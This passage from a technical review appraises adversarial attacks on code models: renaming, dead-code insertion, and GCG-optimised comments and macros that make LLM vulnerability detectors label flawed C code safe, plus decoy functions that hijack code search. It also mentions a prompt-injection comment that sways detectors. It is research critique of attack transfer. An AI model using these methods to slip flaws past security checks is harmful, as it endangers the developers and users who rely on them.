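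The main test used the same prompt for the original and the altered code, so it probably had less noise than the table shows. But rewording the prompt doesn't test how an LLM reacts to random edits, which might cause more errors. The table therefore can't replace a control with random edits, and subtracting its figures from the ASR wouldn't give the effect of seq2seq.

Another test points to a real effect on GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues allowed the LLMs to answer "I don't know". GPT-3.5 did so for 278 of the 1,000 unaltered functions. After the edits, it did so for 505 of the 607 functions that it had originally named correctly, and it named only 63 of them correctly. Even if all 278 earlier "I don't know" answers had been for those 607 functions, the share of such answers would have risen from 46% to 83%. Instability alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The edits made GPT-3.5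 answer "I don't know" more often, although random edits might have had the same effect.

GPT-4 never used the option on either version of the code, but offering it lowered the number of unaltered functions that GPT-4 named correctly from 670 to 645.

### Code without its layout

The LLMs received the code in the form that seq2seq reads, without line breaks or indentation. Spaces replaced the underscores in names, so that a typical statement looked like this:

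`self . application name = application name`

This matters more in Python than in most languages, because Python uses indentation to mark where a branch ends. Suppose an attacker inserts a false branch and the LLM sees the following:

`if false : traverse = 1 self . password = password`

In the real program, the password assignment comes after the branch and runs normally. The flattened text doesn't show this, so the assignment could just as well belong to the part that never runs. The edit preserves the original program's behaviour, but an LLM given only this text cannot determine that behaviour with certainty.

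LLMs can often guess correctly. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to clean up the message-sending function, both restored the right indentation. GPT-4 removed all the inserted code, but GPT-3.5 left some of it in with one of the prompts. This is only one example, and in the main test the LLMs had to reply with one word, without writing out a cleaned-up version first.

The missing layout can't explain the whole ASR, because the unaltered functions had none either. It could still have made the edits more harmful than they would be in normally formatted code. It may also partly explain why GPT-4 got a third of the functions wrong before the edits, although a far smaller model had named all of them correctly. Since programmers normally give LLMs properly formatted code, these rates may not apply to ordinary use.

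Zhang and colleagues treat their attack success rates as a lower bound because they expect anything that improves an LLM's accuracy, such as the short list of names, to make it less vulnerable.

This is plausible for the total number of errors, since a longer list would contain more names that an altered function could suggest. But random edits and ordinary instability could also change the answer more often with a longer list. A higher ASR on the full list would therefore not mean that targeting seq2seq caused more of the errors.

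### Letting the LLM write the attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeat the transfer results in *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, a shorter conference version of the study, and add an attack that doesn't need a small model. They presented the paper in the new ideas and emerging results track at ASE 2024, a software engineering conference, and describe the experiments as "preliminary" in the abstract.

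The new attack uses an LLM to write misleading print statements. For a function called `open`, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The attacker asks the LLM for the opposite of the function's name, and the LLM answers `close`.
2. The attacker renames the function `close` and inserts a print statement with a blank in it at a random place.
3. The LLM fills in the blank. Because of the false name, it might write something like "connection closed".
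4. The attacker removes the function's name and asks the LLM to name the function.

The inserted text then suggests the opposite of what the function does. The attacker needs to know the correct name but doesn't need gradients, a source model or a search through thousands of words. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the same functions as before.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
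|---|---|---|
| Computed on seq2seq, up to five sites | 29.49% | 21.04% |
| One LLM-written print statement | 40.69% | 18.66% |
| Five LLM-written print statements | 50.91% | 21.94% |

A single print statement fooled GPT-3.5 more often than up to five edits optimised on seq2seq, and five print statements fooled it about half the time. On GPT-4, the success rates of the three attacks were too close to rank. The print statements are just text that fits the wrong name, so an attacker who could write such text had little reason to compute edits on seq2seq.

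The results fit claim (c), that LLMs rely on surface cues, at least for GPT-3.5. A printed message doesn't affect the rest of the function, but it can contain words that suggest a different name. However, the attack selects functions in the same way as the transfer test and also lacks a control. Printing a neutral word at the same places would separate the effect of the text's meaning from the effect of adding a statement. GPT-4 lost 8% of its correct answers when only the prompt changed, so the misleading text could have quite a small effect on it.

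### code2seq and newer models

Zhang and colleagues computed all their adversarial programs on seq2seq, though they also name code2seq as an earlier model with this weakness and write, in discussing related work, that attacks on models "such as seq2seq or code2seq" transfer to LLMs. Since then, nobody appears to have published a test of whether programs altered to fool code2seq also fool an LLM.

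Some transfer seems likely, because LLMs have probably learned many of the same associations between names and a function's purpose from public code.

Other weaknesses of code2seq have no obvious counterpart in an LLM, which receives the whole function instead of a sample of paths. An LLM processes the words of a name in order instead of adding up their vectors, so the repeated-word names of Springer and colleagues might not fool it. Those names would be easy to test on an LLM because the attack needs only a list of influential words. Random words repeated five times would be a suitable control.

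The seq2seq experiment doesn't seem to have a published replication on newer LLMs either. Later transfer studies have mostly used larger source models. *A Small Leak Sinks All* (2025) reports that attacks transferred from CodeBERT-class models to LLMs for code succeed up to 64% of the time. Wang and colleagues used CodeT5+ to compute new names that lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy in finding a described Python function from 95% to 79%, so current LLMs aren't immune to transferred edits. But CodeT5+ is a pre-trained transformer, much closer to an LLM in design and training than seq2seq is.

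## Do attacks built on CodeBERT-class models reach LLMs?

CodeBERT-class models are pre-trained transformers, which makes them more similar to LLMs than the seq2seq model that Zhang and colleagues used. CodeBERT was trained to predict hidden tokens from the code on both sides, though, whereas most LLMs are trained to predict the next token. If similar models have similar weaknesses, attacks on CodeBERT should transfer to LLMs more easily than attacks on seq2seq.

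### Natural-looking names without gradients

Early attacks often chose names that no programmer would use. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a small C function in which an older attack, MHM, changes the model's answer by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The paper's own attack, ALERT, also changes the answer, but by renaming `buffer` to `queue`.

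ALERT finds such names by hiding a variable's name, having CodeBERT predict words that fit the gap, as it did in pre-training, and keeping the 30 candidates most similar to the original. To decide which variable to rename first, it replaces each one with a marker for "unknown" and measures how far the attacked model's confidence in the right answer falls. It then renames the variables in that order, choosing for each the name that lowers the confidence most. If the model still answers correctly, a genetic algorithm combines and mutates the partial solutions.

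ALERT had an attack success rate of 53.62% against a CodeBERT model fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities, compared with 35.66% for MHM choosing from the same candidate names. ALERT doesn't use gradients, but it needs the pre-trained model that the attacked model was fine-tuned from. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) therefore calls it a gray-box attack rather than a black-box one.

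Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, also use CodeBERT to suggest replacements, but they attack models that translate, repair or summarise code. On PHP functions, their attack lowered the BLEU score of CodeT5's summaries from 20.06 to 11.06. The edits don't strictly preserve semantics, because they can add or remove an operator or change a type from `byte` to `bytes`. Human annotators found that only 60% to 76% of the altered programs, depending on the language, were syntactically correct. Jha and Reddy call the attack transferable in the sense that an attacker can run it afresh on other tasks and languages, which is claim (b).

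Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, compared five attacks on CodeBERT and two similar models. MHM had the highest average ASR, at 57.83%. It draws new names at random and uses the model's responses to decide which to keep, with about 1,600 queries per program, so its result isn't a baseline for random renaming. ALERT's natural names were less effective, averaging 20.32%. An attack that changed the code's structure, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops, averaged only 12.12%.

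The same study shows how much an ASR depends on the model under attack. ALERT's ASR against CodeBERT as a vulnerability detector was only 4.23%, compared with 53.62% in the ALERT paper. CodeBERT was 98.7% accurate on the Java test cases Du and colleagues used, but 63.76% accurate on the C functions in the ALERT paper. A classifier only slightly better than guessing is probably unsure about many programs, so a small edit can change its answer.

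### Learning what to insert and where

An attacker who uses a smaller model to attack an LLM may not know what task the LLM will perform. *Exploiting the Adversarial Example Vulnerability of Transfer Learning of Source Code* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has only a public pre-trained model and no access to the classifier built on it. Its method, CodeTAE, applies several kinds of semantics-preserving transformation and uses a genetic algorithm to find new identifier names.

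In *A Small Leak Sinks All*, Li and Tang extend this idea to LLMs. Their method, HABITAT, picks three places in a program and, without renaming anything, inserts one of six things at each: a branch that never runs, a loop that never runs, an unused variable, a function that nothing calls, a comment or an empty print statement. It chooses the places by masking each possible position in turn and measuring how far the source model's vector for the program moves.

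To choose what to insert, HABITAT uses a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. At each place, every type of insertion a has the score

score(a) = Q(a) + α · √(2 ln t / N(a))

Q(a) is the estimated reward of that insertion, N(a) is how often the algorithm has tried it, t is the total number of tries, and α sets how much the algorithm explores. The first term favours insertions that have worked well, and the second favours those the algorithm has rarely tried. The reward is how far the program's vector moves, plus a bonus if the classifier's prediction changes. HABITAT needs the classifier's predictions to compute this bonus, although Li and Tang describe it as needing no access to the classifier.

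They tested it on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder with two tasks, identifying who wrote a Python program (authorship attribution) and deciding whether a C function is vulnerable (defect detection). The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the three models.

| Task | CodeTAE | Random insertions | HABITAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 10.83% | 16.88% | 25.92% |
| Defect detection | 10.58% | 11.54% | 23.57% |

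HABITAT beat random insertions on both tasks, so it evidently learned something about the models. But random insertions achieved between half and two thirds of HABITAT's success rate, and they also beat CodeTAE. The paper doesn't state how many attempts the random version had.

The authorship results are based on only 90 to 100 programs per model. The attack success rate against CodeBERT is 25.53% in the main comparison and 32.98% in another test with apparently the same settings, a difference almost as large as HABITAT's lead over random insertions. On defect detection, the classifiers performed poorly even before the attack. UniXcoder labelled only 44.14% of the C functions correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

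The table's figures also aren't transfer rates, because HABITAT learned on the same model it attacked. A later stage of the method tests transfer by recording which insertions worked on one model and using that record to guide the attack on another. On defect detection, guidance from both of the other models made practically no difference. The average ASR rose from 12.45% to 12.50% for CodeBERT and from 41.68% to 42.18% for CodeT5, and fell from 20.57% to 19.94% for UniXcoder. On authorship attribution, Li and Tang report rates of up to 36% with guidance, but these are the best of eight settings on the same small set of programs.

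### What the LLM figures measure

Li and Tang then gave the altered programs to CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder and StarCoder2-3B. They report attack success rates of up to 64.56% on CodeLlama-7B and between 3.16% and 9.90% on StarCoder.

The small models had to name a program's author or look for a vulnerability. Each LLM instead received the original program along with the altered one and had to decide whether the two do the same thing. The prompt also included instructions to ignore code that never runs, unused variables and functions, and comments, which covers nearly everything that HABITAT inserts.

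HABITAT's edits preserve behaviour, so the right answer for every pair was "yes". The paper defines the ASR as 1 minus precision, where precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Since no "yes" could be wrong, every ASR would be zero by this definition. The published numbers instead match 1 minus recall, which here is the share of pairs for which the LLM answered "no".

An LLM would therefore have an ASR of 100% if it always answered "no" and 0% if it always answered "yes", regardless of the code. CodeLlama-7B may have answered "no" so often because of the insertions, or because it tends to answer "no" to this kind of question. StarCoder's low rates could likewise mean that it handled the edits correctly or that it usually answers "yes". The test had no pairs of programs that really differ and no pairs of identical programs, both of which would help to tell these explanations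 apart. It also had no pairs with random insertions.

The defect detection results give some reason to doubt that the source models mattered much:

| Source model | ASR on the source model | "No" from CodeLlama-7B | "No" from StarCoder | "No" from StarCoder2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12.45% | 57.74% | 5.86% | 23.43% |
| CodeT5 | 41.68% | 55.61% | 9.09% | 25.67% |
| UniXcoder | 20.57% | 64.56% | 3.16% | 15.82% |

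HABITAT fooled CodeT5 more than three times as often as it fooled CodeBERT, but CodeLlama-7B answered "no" to the two sets of programs at nearly the same rate. With CodeBERT as the source model, CodeLlama-7B answered "no" to 138 of 239 programs (57.74%). Even with its best settings, HABITAT fooled CodeBERT on only about 38 of those 239. So at least 100 of the 138 apparent successes against CodeLlama-7B were programs that had failed to fool CodeBERT.

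The amount of inserted code doesn't explain the rates either. With three insertion points, HABITAT changed 5% to 6% of the tokens in the C functions and 22% to 64% in the Python programs. Yet CodeLlama-7B returned "no" less often for the Python programs (17% to 42%). Its output may depend more on the language or length of the code than on the edits.

These results show that CodeLlama-7B often failed to recognise two equivalent programs as equivalent, which is a weakness in itself. But the experiment didn't test whether the same insertions would make an LLM name the wrong author or miss a vulnerability, so it neither establishes nor rules out transfer. The 64% is therefore not comparable with the 21% to 53% that Zhang and colleagues found, whose LLMs had to name functions, as the source model did.

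### Do the models share weak points?

Li and Tang also looked for reasons why attacks might transfer, but their clearest finding is evidence against transfer. In each of 100 programs, they ranked places by how much each one affected a model's vector. The correlation between rankings was below 0.1 for most pairs of models, so a place that strongly affects CodeBERT's vector is hardly more likely than any other to strongly affect UniXcoder's. HABITAT's choice of places is therefore unlikely to help much against a different model.

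The type of insertion looks more promising as an explanation, and Li and Tang conclude that it is a main cause of transfer. Branches and loops that never run were among the successful insertions on all three small models, although the proportions varied. Loops made up 52.7% of the insertions in successful attacks on UniXcoder, while CodeT5 was more susceptible to branches that never run and uncalled functions. But if such branches work on most models, an attacker can insert them anywhere and has little need for a source model. The result therefore fits claim (c), or a general sensitivity to extra code, better than claim (a), and it comes entirely from small models.

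They also offer an explanation based on the distances between the models' vectors. They report a distance of 3.559 between CodeT5 and CodeLlama, and of about 21.9 between CodeBERT and each of the other two. They infer that CodeT5 and CodeLlama represent code in similar ways, which would make attacks transfer more easily between them.

The calculation subtracts one model's vector from the other's, position by position. This makes sense only if each position means the same thing in both models, and nothing in their training ensures that. The reported distances are about what one would get from three unrelated vectors with lengths of roughly 21.8 for CodeBERT, 2.9 for CodeT5 and 2.0 for CodeLlama. CodeBERT would then be far from the other two simply because its vectors contain larger numbers.

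The paper's other similarity measure, which compares only the directions of the vectors, supports this reading. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, and the averages for different types of model are between about 0 and 0.051. The success rates don't consistently fit the explanation either. On authorship attribution, CodeLlama-7B answered "no" most often to programs altered with CodeT5, but on defect detection it answered "no" least often to programs altered with CodeT5.

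### Misleading code search

Few other studies test attacks built on CodeBERT-class models against LLMs. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to write its edits but tests them only on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. In vulnerability detection, *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* reports that new names computed on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fooled a 32-billion-parameter LLM only about 7% of the time, compared with 27% for names computed on a 14-billion-parameter model. This suggests that attacks built on models much smaller than the target may transfer poorly.

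The best evidence comes from the attack on code search by Wang and colleagues, whose source model, CodeT5+, has 110 million parameters. A code search engine turns a query and every function in its collection into vectors, and ranks the functions by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The attacker takes an unrelated function and renames its identifiers to make it look like a match. For each part of a name, the attack picks the replacement with the highest value of

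(e′ − e) · g + 0.1 · max (e_q · e′)

Here e is the vector of the current word, e′ is the vector of its replacement, and g is the gradient of the similarity score, summed over every occurrence of the word. The first term estimates how much the change will raise the score. The second is higher for replacements that resemble some word q in the query. A further rule preserves the naming style by requiring the replacement to have at least as many underscores as the original name.

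In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the function, `write_fits`, writes a table to a file. One version of the attack renames the function `load_fast` and its variables `data` and `to_data`. This raises the function's similarity to the query from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a search model with 7 billion parameters that the attack did not use.

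On Nomic-embed-code, the similarity between the query and the Python function rose in 98.95% of 10,000 pairs. There is no particular reason to expect random edits to move a function towards one chosen query, so a random control matters less here than for an attack success rate.

The effect on search results depends heavily on how many functions are altered. In a severe test, the researchers altered 10% of the wrong candidates separately for each query, creating about 50 decoys per query. The share of queries for which Nomic-embed-code ranked the right function first fell from 73.8% to 3%. They also put 20 decoys, one for each of 20 queries, into a single collection of 500 functions. The right function often lost first place but stayed in the top five for 95% of the queries, the same share as before.

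In the function-picking test on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, only two of the wrong candidates were decoys. The right function was unaltered, so errors on altered code could lower accuracy only if they led the LLM to choose a different function. The next table compares the full attack with versions that lack one component. The first two columns show the average rise in similarity, multiplied by 100, on the 10,000 Python pairs. The last two show the accuracy lost in percentage points, averaged over five programming languages.

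| Version of the attack | CodeT5+ | Nomic-embed-code | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 38.9 | 39.3 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| Without gradients | 30.9 | 35.4 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Without similarity to the query's words | 30.9 | 22.7 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Without the naming-style rule | 39.5 | 40.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Without gradients, the attack still caused over 60% of the full version's accuracy loss on both LLMs. Gradients added another six or seven points of loss, and this added loss best fits claim (a).

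Success on the source model did not reliably predict success on the LLMs. The version without the style rule had the largest effect on CodeT5+ but the smallest on both LLMs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the incoherent names it produces, which were less convincing to the LLMs. This version also serves as a partial control, because its odd-looking names lowered the LLMs' performance by only about four points even though they were optimised for CodeT5+. Decoys with neutral names would probably also lower performance only slightly. The LLMs seem to have chosen the decoys mainly because their names made sense and matched the description, which is the reliance on surface cues described in claim (c).

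Wang and colleagues also adapted DAMP, the attack by Yefet and colleagues, to code search. On OASIS, a search model with 1.5 billion parameters, it raised the similarity by 10.5 points on the same scale. The same altered functions gained 10.8 points on CodeT5+, 12.7 on Voyage-code-3 and 16.2 on Nomic-embed-code. DAMP evidently transferred better here than between the graph networks in the original study, probably in part because the code search attack pushes code towards a meaning that all the models have learned to recognise, instead of towards any wrong answer.

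A test with reworded queries supports this. The researchers had an LLM write paraphrases in which about 41% of the words were new, and the altered functions kept most of their gain in similarity. On Nomic-embed-code, the gain fell only from about 39 points to 35. The new names evidently matched the query's meaning, not just its words. Wang and colleagues say the cause of the transfer remains unclear. They suspect the models learned from some of the same code, but too few developers publish their training data to check.

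## Can LLM vulnerability detectors be fooled by attacks computed on other models?

An LLM can act as a vulnerability detector when prompted to say whether a function contains a security flaw. Some development teams run such detectors on new code before accepting it, so an attacker who can change the answer from "vulnerable" to "safe" can get a flaw past the check. Vulnerability detection also suits research on attack transfer better than function naming does, because it has only two possible answers and an LLM can't be marked wrong for choosing a synonym.

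In *Semantics-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026, later retitled *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*), Sun, Oprea and Wong computed adversarial text on one LLM and tried it unchanged on six others. This tests claim (a), that the same altered program fools both models. For four of the six, they also computed text on the detector itself, which tests claim (b), that the same method works when the attacker reruns it on the target model. The source model and the targets all had the same task, unlike in the HABITAT experiment.

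### One text for every program

The test set consists of 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public collections, without duplicates. Sun and colleagues used five kinds of edit:

- renaming a variable
- adding a comment
- adding a block that the compiler skips because a setting is switched off
- defining a macro (a named shorthand in C) that the program never uses
- adding a branch that never runs

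The attack consists of choosing a short text for each edit, such as the new variable name or part of the comment. Srikant and colleagues chose new words for each program, whereas Sun and colleagues computed one text for each kind of edit and used it in all the functions.

Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is best known for producing text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It resembles DAMP, the attack by Yefet and colleagues, in that the gradient estimates which replacement would help most at each position. GCG then runs the model on many of the promising candidates, keeps the best one and repeats the process, here for up to 500 steps. It looks for the text σ that maximises

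J(σ) = average over 10 functions of [log p(safe) − log p(vulnerable)]

where p is the probability the source model gives to each answer when the function contains σ. Only ten functions were used to choose the text, so a high success rate on thousands of others means that the text works on code in general.

The source model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model. The targets were the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama 3.1-8B, StarCoder2-15B, CodeAstra (a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in finding vulnerabilities), GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. The newest target, GPT-5-mini, dates from August 2025.

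To check the edits, Sun and colleagues compiled 1,434 of the altered functions. The four kinds of insertion never caused a compilation error, but 9.1% of the renamed functions failed to compile, mostly because the new name clashed with one from a standard library. The researchers counted these cases as failed attacks, along with any reply that wasn't in the required format. They didn't run the programs, so the claim that the edits preserve behaviour depends on how they were designed.

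### How often the text transferred

The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of flaws a detector found in the original code that it called safe after the edit. These are the rates for text computed on the 14B model:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Llama 3.1-8B | CodeAstra | StarCoder2-15B | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 26.94% | 34.66% | 4.72% | 1.31% | 31.09% | 10.62% |
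| Comment | 91.53% | 64.50% | 78.60% | 4.00% | 65.48% | 18.34% |
| Skipped block | 98.84% | 99.03% | 42.59% | 0.18% | 71.61% | 28.14% |
| Unused macro | 85.81% | 96.33% | 75.48% | 86.83% | 42.35% | 21.57% |
| Dead branch | 63.15% | 59.79% | 72.12% | 1.58% | 19.09% | 17.58% |

Of the flaws GPT-4o had found, 87.00% were hidden by at least one of the five edits. The figure was 44.04% for GPT-5-mini and between about 87% and 99% for the other four detectors.

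Sun and colleagues call the remaining share complete resistance:

complete resistance = flaws still detected after each of the five edits / flaws detected in the original code

The five edits are tested one at a time. A detector's complete resistance is the share of flaws it found in the original code that it still finds in all five edited versions. When Sun and colleagues computed the text on CodeAstra itself, CodeAstra's complete resistance was 0.12% (4 of 3,454 flaws). Against transferred text, complete resistance was 13% for GPT-4o (299 of 2,300) and 56% for GPT-5-mini (2,060 of 3,681).

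Under this measure, the attacker gets five attempts per flaw. An attacker with only one attempt could use the best single edit, which hid 71.61% of the flaws from GPT-4o and 28.14% from GPT-5-mini.

Random edits would also succeed more often with five attempts. If each of five random edits independently hid 13% of the flaws, at least one would work on about half of them. The true figure would probably be lower, because flaws are easier to hide in some functions than in others. GPT-5-mini's five rates, for example, would combine to 66% if they were independent, but the actual figure was 44%. Without a random control for all five edits, it is unclear how much of that 44% came from the source model.

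### Optimised text against random text

Sun and colleagues ran such a control for comments, filling the same kind of comment with random text of the same length. The random text succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the optimised text. The 91.5% matches the transfer result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The 13.2% should also include any answers that would have changed by themselves, so instability can't explain much of the difference.

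This is the clearest evidence for claim (a) so far, but it concerns transfer between LLMs, and the two models belong to the same family and probably learned from much of the same data. Optimised comments also hid about 65% of the flaws from both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B, which come from other developers. The paper does not separately report how often random comments fooled these detectors, but they would have to work about five times as well as they did on the 32B model to explain the results, so transfer is likely there too. Optimised comments had lower success rates on GPT-5-mini (18.34%) and StarCoder2-15B (4.00%), where random comments might have done as well.

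The results for skipped blocks, macros and dead branches are harder to interpret because the paper reports no random control for them. The optimised text sits inside fixed wording that includes terms suggesting the code is safe. An LLM that relies on such terms might change its answer regardless of the optimised text. The random comments contained their own fixed wording and still rarely worked, but this doesn't show that the fixed wording in the other edits is equally ineffective.

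Two results suggest that attacks sometimes succeeded mainly because of the fixed wording, or simply the presence of the edit. Skipped blocks hid 99.03% of flaws from Llama 3.1-8B whether the text was computed on the 14B model or on Llama itself. For StarCoder2-15B, macros had nearly the same success rate with either text (86.83% and 85.25%). But on CodeAstra, the success rate of skipped blocks fell from 42.59% to 16.62% when the text changed, so the optimised text clearly mattered there. Repeating the test with the same fixed wording and random text would show how much the optimised text contributes.

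Sun and colleagues also tested a form of prompt injection, using a comment written to influence the detector's answer directly. It needed no optimisation and succeeded 55% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. They kept it out of their main test because it exploits how LLMs respond to text in the prompt rather than their understanding of code. Even so, an attacker who can use it has much less reason to compute an attack on a source model.

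Transfer looks much weaker for renaming. Random names succeeded 7% to 30% of the time across the detectors. Transferred names slightly exceeded that range only on Llama 3.1-8B (34.66%) and GPT-4o (31.09%). On CodeAstra (4.72%) and StarCoder2-15B (1.31%), they fell below the range, so they may have worked less well than random names. Renaming is the edit that most closely resembles the early attacks on code2vec and the graph networks.

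### Does a small source model help?

Sun and colleagues also varied the size of the source model for renaming attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. This is the closest test of whether an attack computed on a small model can fool a large one.

| Source of the new name | ASR on the 32B model | Flaws hidden, out of 1,121 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 6–7% | about 67–78 |
| Model with 14 billion parameters | 26.94% | 302 |
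| The 32B model itself | 92.60% | 1,038 |

Attacks computed on the two small models show no sign of working better than random names against the 32B model. Their success rates of 6% to 7% are at or below the bottom of the range for random names, so this holds whatever the exact random rate for the 32B model is. Sun and colleagues conclude that even small models produce some transfer because these rates are above zero, but random names also have success rates above zero.

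Whether the name computed on the 14B model did better than random names depends on where in the range the 32B model falls. The 14B model's name hid about 20 percentage points more flaws from the 32B model if random names hid 7%, but no more if they hid 30%. Only the name computed on the 32B model itself is clearly better than random, by at least 62 points.

The rise from 7% to 27% could also have causes other than size. Each transfer rate comes from a single optimised name, and another run might have produced one that transferred better or worse. Sun and colleagues repeated the optimisation with different random seeds only for renaming attacks computed on the target itself. They also used only three source sizes and one target.

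Another test suggests that computing the attack on a larger model may not be enough to make it transfer. Sun and colleagues tried the name computed on the 32B model against GPT-5-mini, and it succeeded 13.4% of the time, compared with 10.62% for the name from the 14B model. The 32B name had hidden nearly all the flaws from the model it was computed on, but its success rate on GPT-5-mini was well within the range for random names.

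Zhang and colleagues computed their adversarial programs on a seq2seq model about a tenth the size of the smallest source model here, yet those programs succeeded more often, 21% to 53% of the time. If transfer in function naming also weakens as the source model gets smaller, computing the attacks on seq2seq probably contributed little to those rates, and most of the errors probably came from the LLMs' general sensitivity to altered code.

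However, the two attacks differ in ways that could matter more than model size. Zhang and colleagues made several edits per program using ordinary words, while GCG's names are often unnatural strings that a style checker might reject. The meaningful names that Wang and colleagues computed on CodeT5+ misled much larger LLMs, so a small source model may be enough when the new words make sense.

### Attacking the detector directly

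For three of the detectors, Sun and colleagues used the detector itself to compute the text for all five edits. Each cell lists the ASR with text computed on the 14B model, then the ASR with text computed on the detector.

| Edit | Llama 3.1-8B | CodeAstra | StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 34.66% → 43.49% | 4.72% → 85.41% | 1.31% → 16.27% |
| Comment | 64.50% → 42.01% | 78.60% → 63.06% | 4.00% → 69.59% |
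| Skipped block | 99.03% → 99.03% | 42.59% → 16.62% | 0.18% → 5.45% |
| Unused macro | 96.33% → 65.46% | 75.48% → 98.87% | 86.83% → 85.25% |
| Dead branch | 59.79% → 86.66% | 72.12% → 97.51% | 1.58% → 32.86% |

Renaming provides the best evidence for claim (b), because it has a random baseline. Names computed on the detector itself hid 92.60% of flaws from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 85.41% from CodeAstra and 43.49% from Llama 3.1-8B, all above the random range. The figure for StarCoder2-15B, 16.27%, is within that range. So a gradient-based method similar to the early attacks still works on LLMs with billions of parameters, if the attacker has their weights. For CodeAstra, (b) holds for renaming but (a) fails almost completely, because names computed on the 14B model didn't exploit the detector's weak points.

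Surprisingly, transferred text did better than direct attacks in five of the fifteen cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that transferred text benefits from training on several models, but they computed it on only one. They also suggest that GCG sometimes gets stuck on a mediocre text, which is more convincing. When they tracked its progress on the 14B model, it improved steadily for names but fluctuated for comments. A low success rate for direct attacks therefore doesn't prove that a detector is robust, since a better search might find a more effective text.

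### Detectors that call nearly everything vulnerable

An attack on a detector succeeds only if it changes the detector's answer from "vulnerable" to "safe". A detector that always answered "vulnerable" would therefore have an ASR of 0% and complete resistance of 100%, but it would be useless because it would raise a false alarm on every safe function.

A less extreme detector benefits in the same way. Suppose it gives each function a suspicion score from 0 to 100, the scores of 100 vulnerable functions are spread evenly over that range, and an edit lowers every score by 20. If the detector flags functions scoring above 50, it finds 50 of the vulnerable functions and the edit hides 20 of them, an ASR of 40%. If it flags functions scoring above 10, it finds 90 and the edit still hides 20, but the ASR is 22%. The detector looks almost twice as robust with the lower threshold, although the edit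 lowers its scores by the same amount.

Sun and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 safe functions for five of the six detectors.

| Detector | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 19.2 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 11.4 |

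GPT-5-mini appears the most robust of the six, with 44% of its detected flaws hidden by at least one transferred edit, but it also flags more than half of all safe functions. Over all 5,000 functions, the attack's effect on the two OpenAI models looks more similar. If the attacker always picks an edit that works, the share of flaws found falls by 32 percentage points for GPT-5-mini (from 73.6% to 41.2%) and by 40 points for GPT-4o (from 46.0% to 6.0%). GPT-5-mini would then flag vulnerable functions less often than unaltered safe ones.

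A tendency to answer "vulnerable" can't fully explain GPT-5-mini's low rates, because CodeAstra raises even more false alarms and most of the transferred edits still worked well on it.

Four of the five transferred edits succeeded at most 4% of the time against StarCoder2-15B. The model may still detect the vulnerabilities after these edits, or it may just rarely answer "safe". Sun and colleagues don't report its false-alarm rate, which would help distinguish these explanations. The model doesn't always give the same answer, though, since the unused macro changed 87% of its correct answers.

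CodeAstra flags safe functions about as often as vulnerable ones, so on this evidence it does no better than guessing. It correctly flagged 3,454 vulnerable functions, about as many as it would have by flagging 69% of all functions at random. The fall from 3,454 detections to 4 shows that text that never runs can control its answer, but is little evidence of whether an attacker could hide a flaw from a detector that had actually recognised it.

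Sun and colleagues also applied the edits to the safe functions that each detector had correctly called safe, and none of these answers changed. If the edits just made detectors answer erratically, the detectors should have called some of these functions vulnerable, so the edits evidently push answers in one direction. But Sun and colleagues designed them to push towards "safe". A more informative test would use the false alarms, such as the 181 safe functions that GPT-4o called vulnerable. If the edits changed those answers as often as they hid real flaws, they would be pushing the detector towards "safe" whether or not the code had a flaw.

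### Attacks on trained detectors

Most other attacks on vulnerability detectors target smaller models trained for the task. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines renaming with changes to the program's structure, such as rewriting a loop. It keeps a population of altered versions of the program and moves each one towards the best version found so far. If renaming stops lowering the detector's confidence, the search switches to structural changes, and vice versa.

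HogVul succeeded 75% to 97% of the time against CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on three datasets, averaging about 87%. ALERT, which only renames variables, averaged 61%, and DIP, which only inserts dead code, averaged 62%. Throughout its search, HogVul queries the detector it is attacking, so these results support (b) for CodeBERT-class models but are not evidence about (a). The paper's "transferability experiment" uses a new dataset, not a new model, and none of the models it attacked was an LLM.

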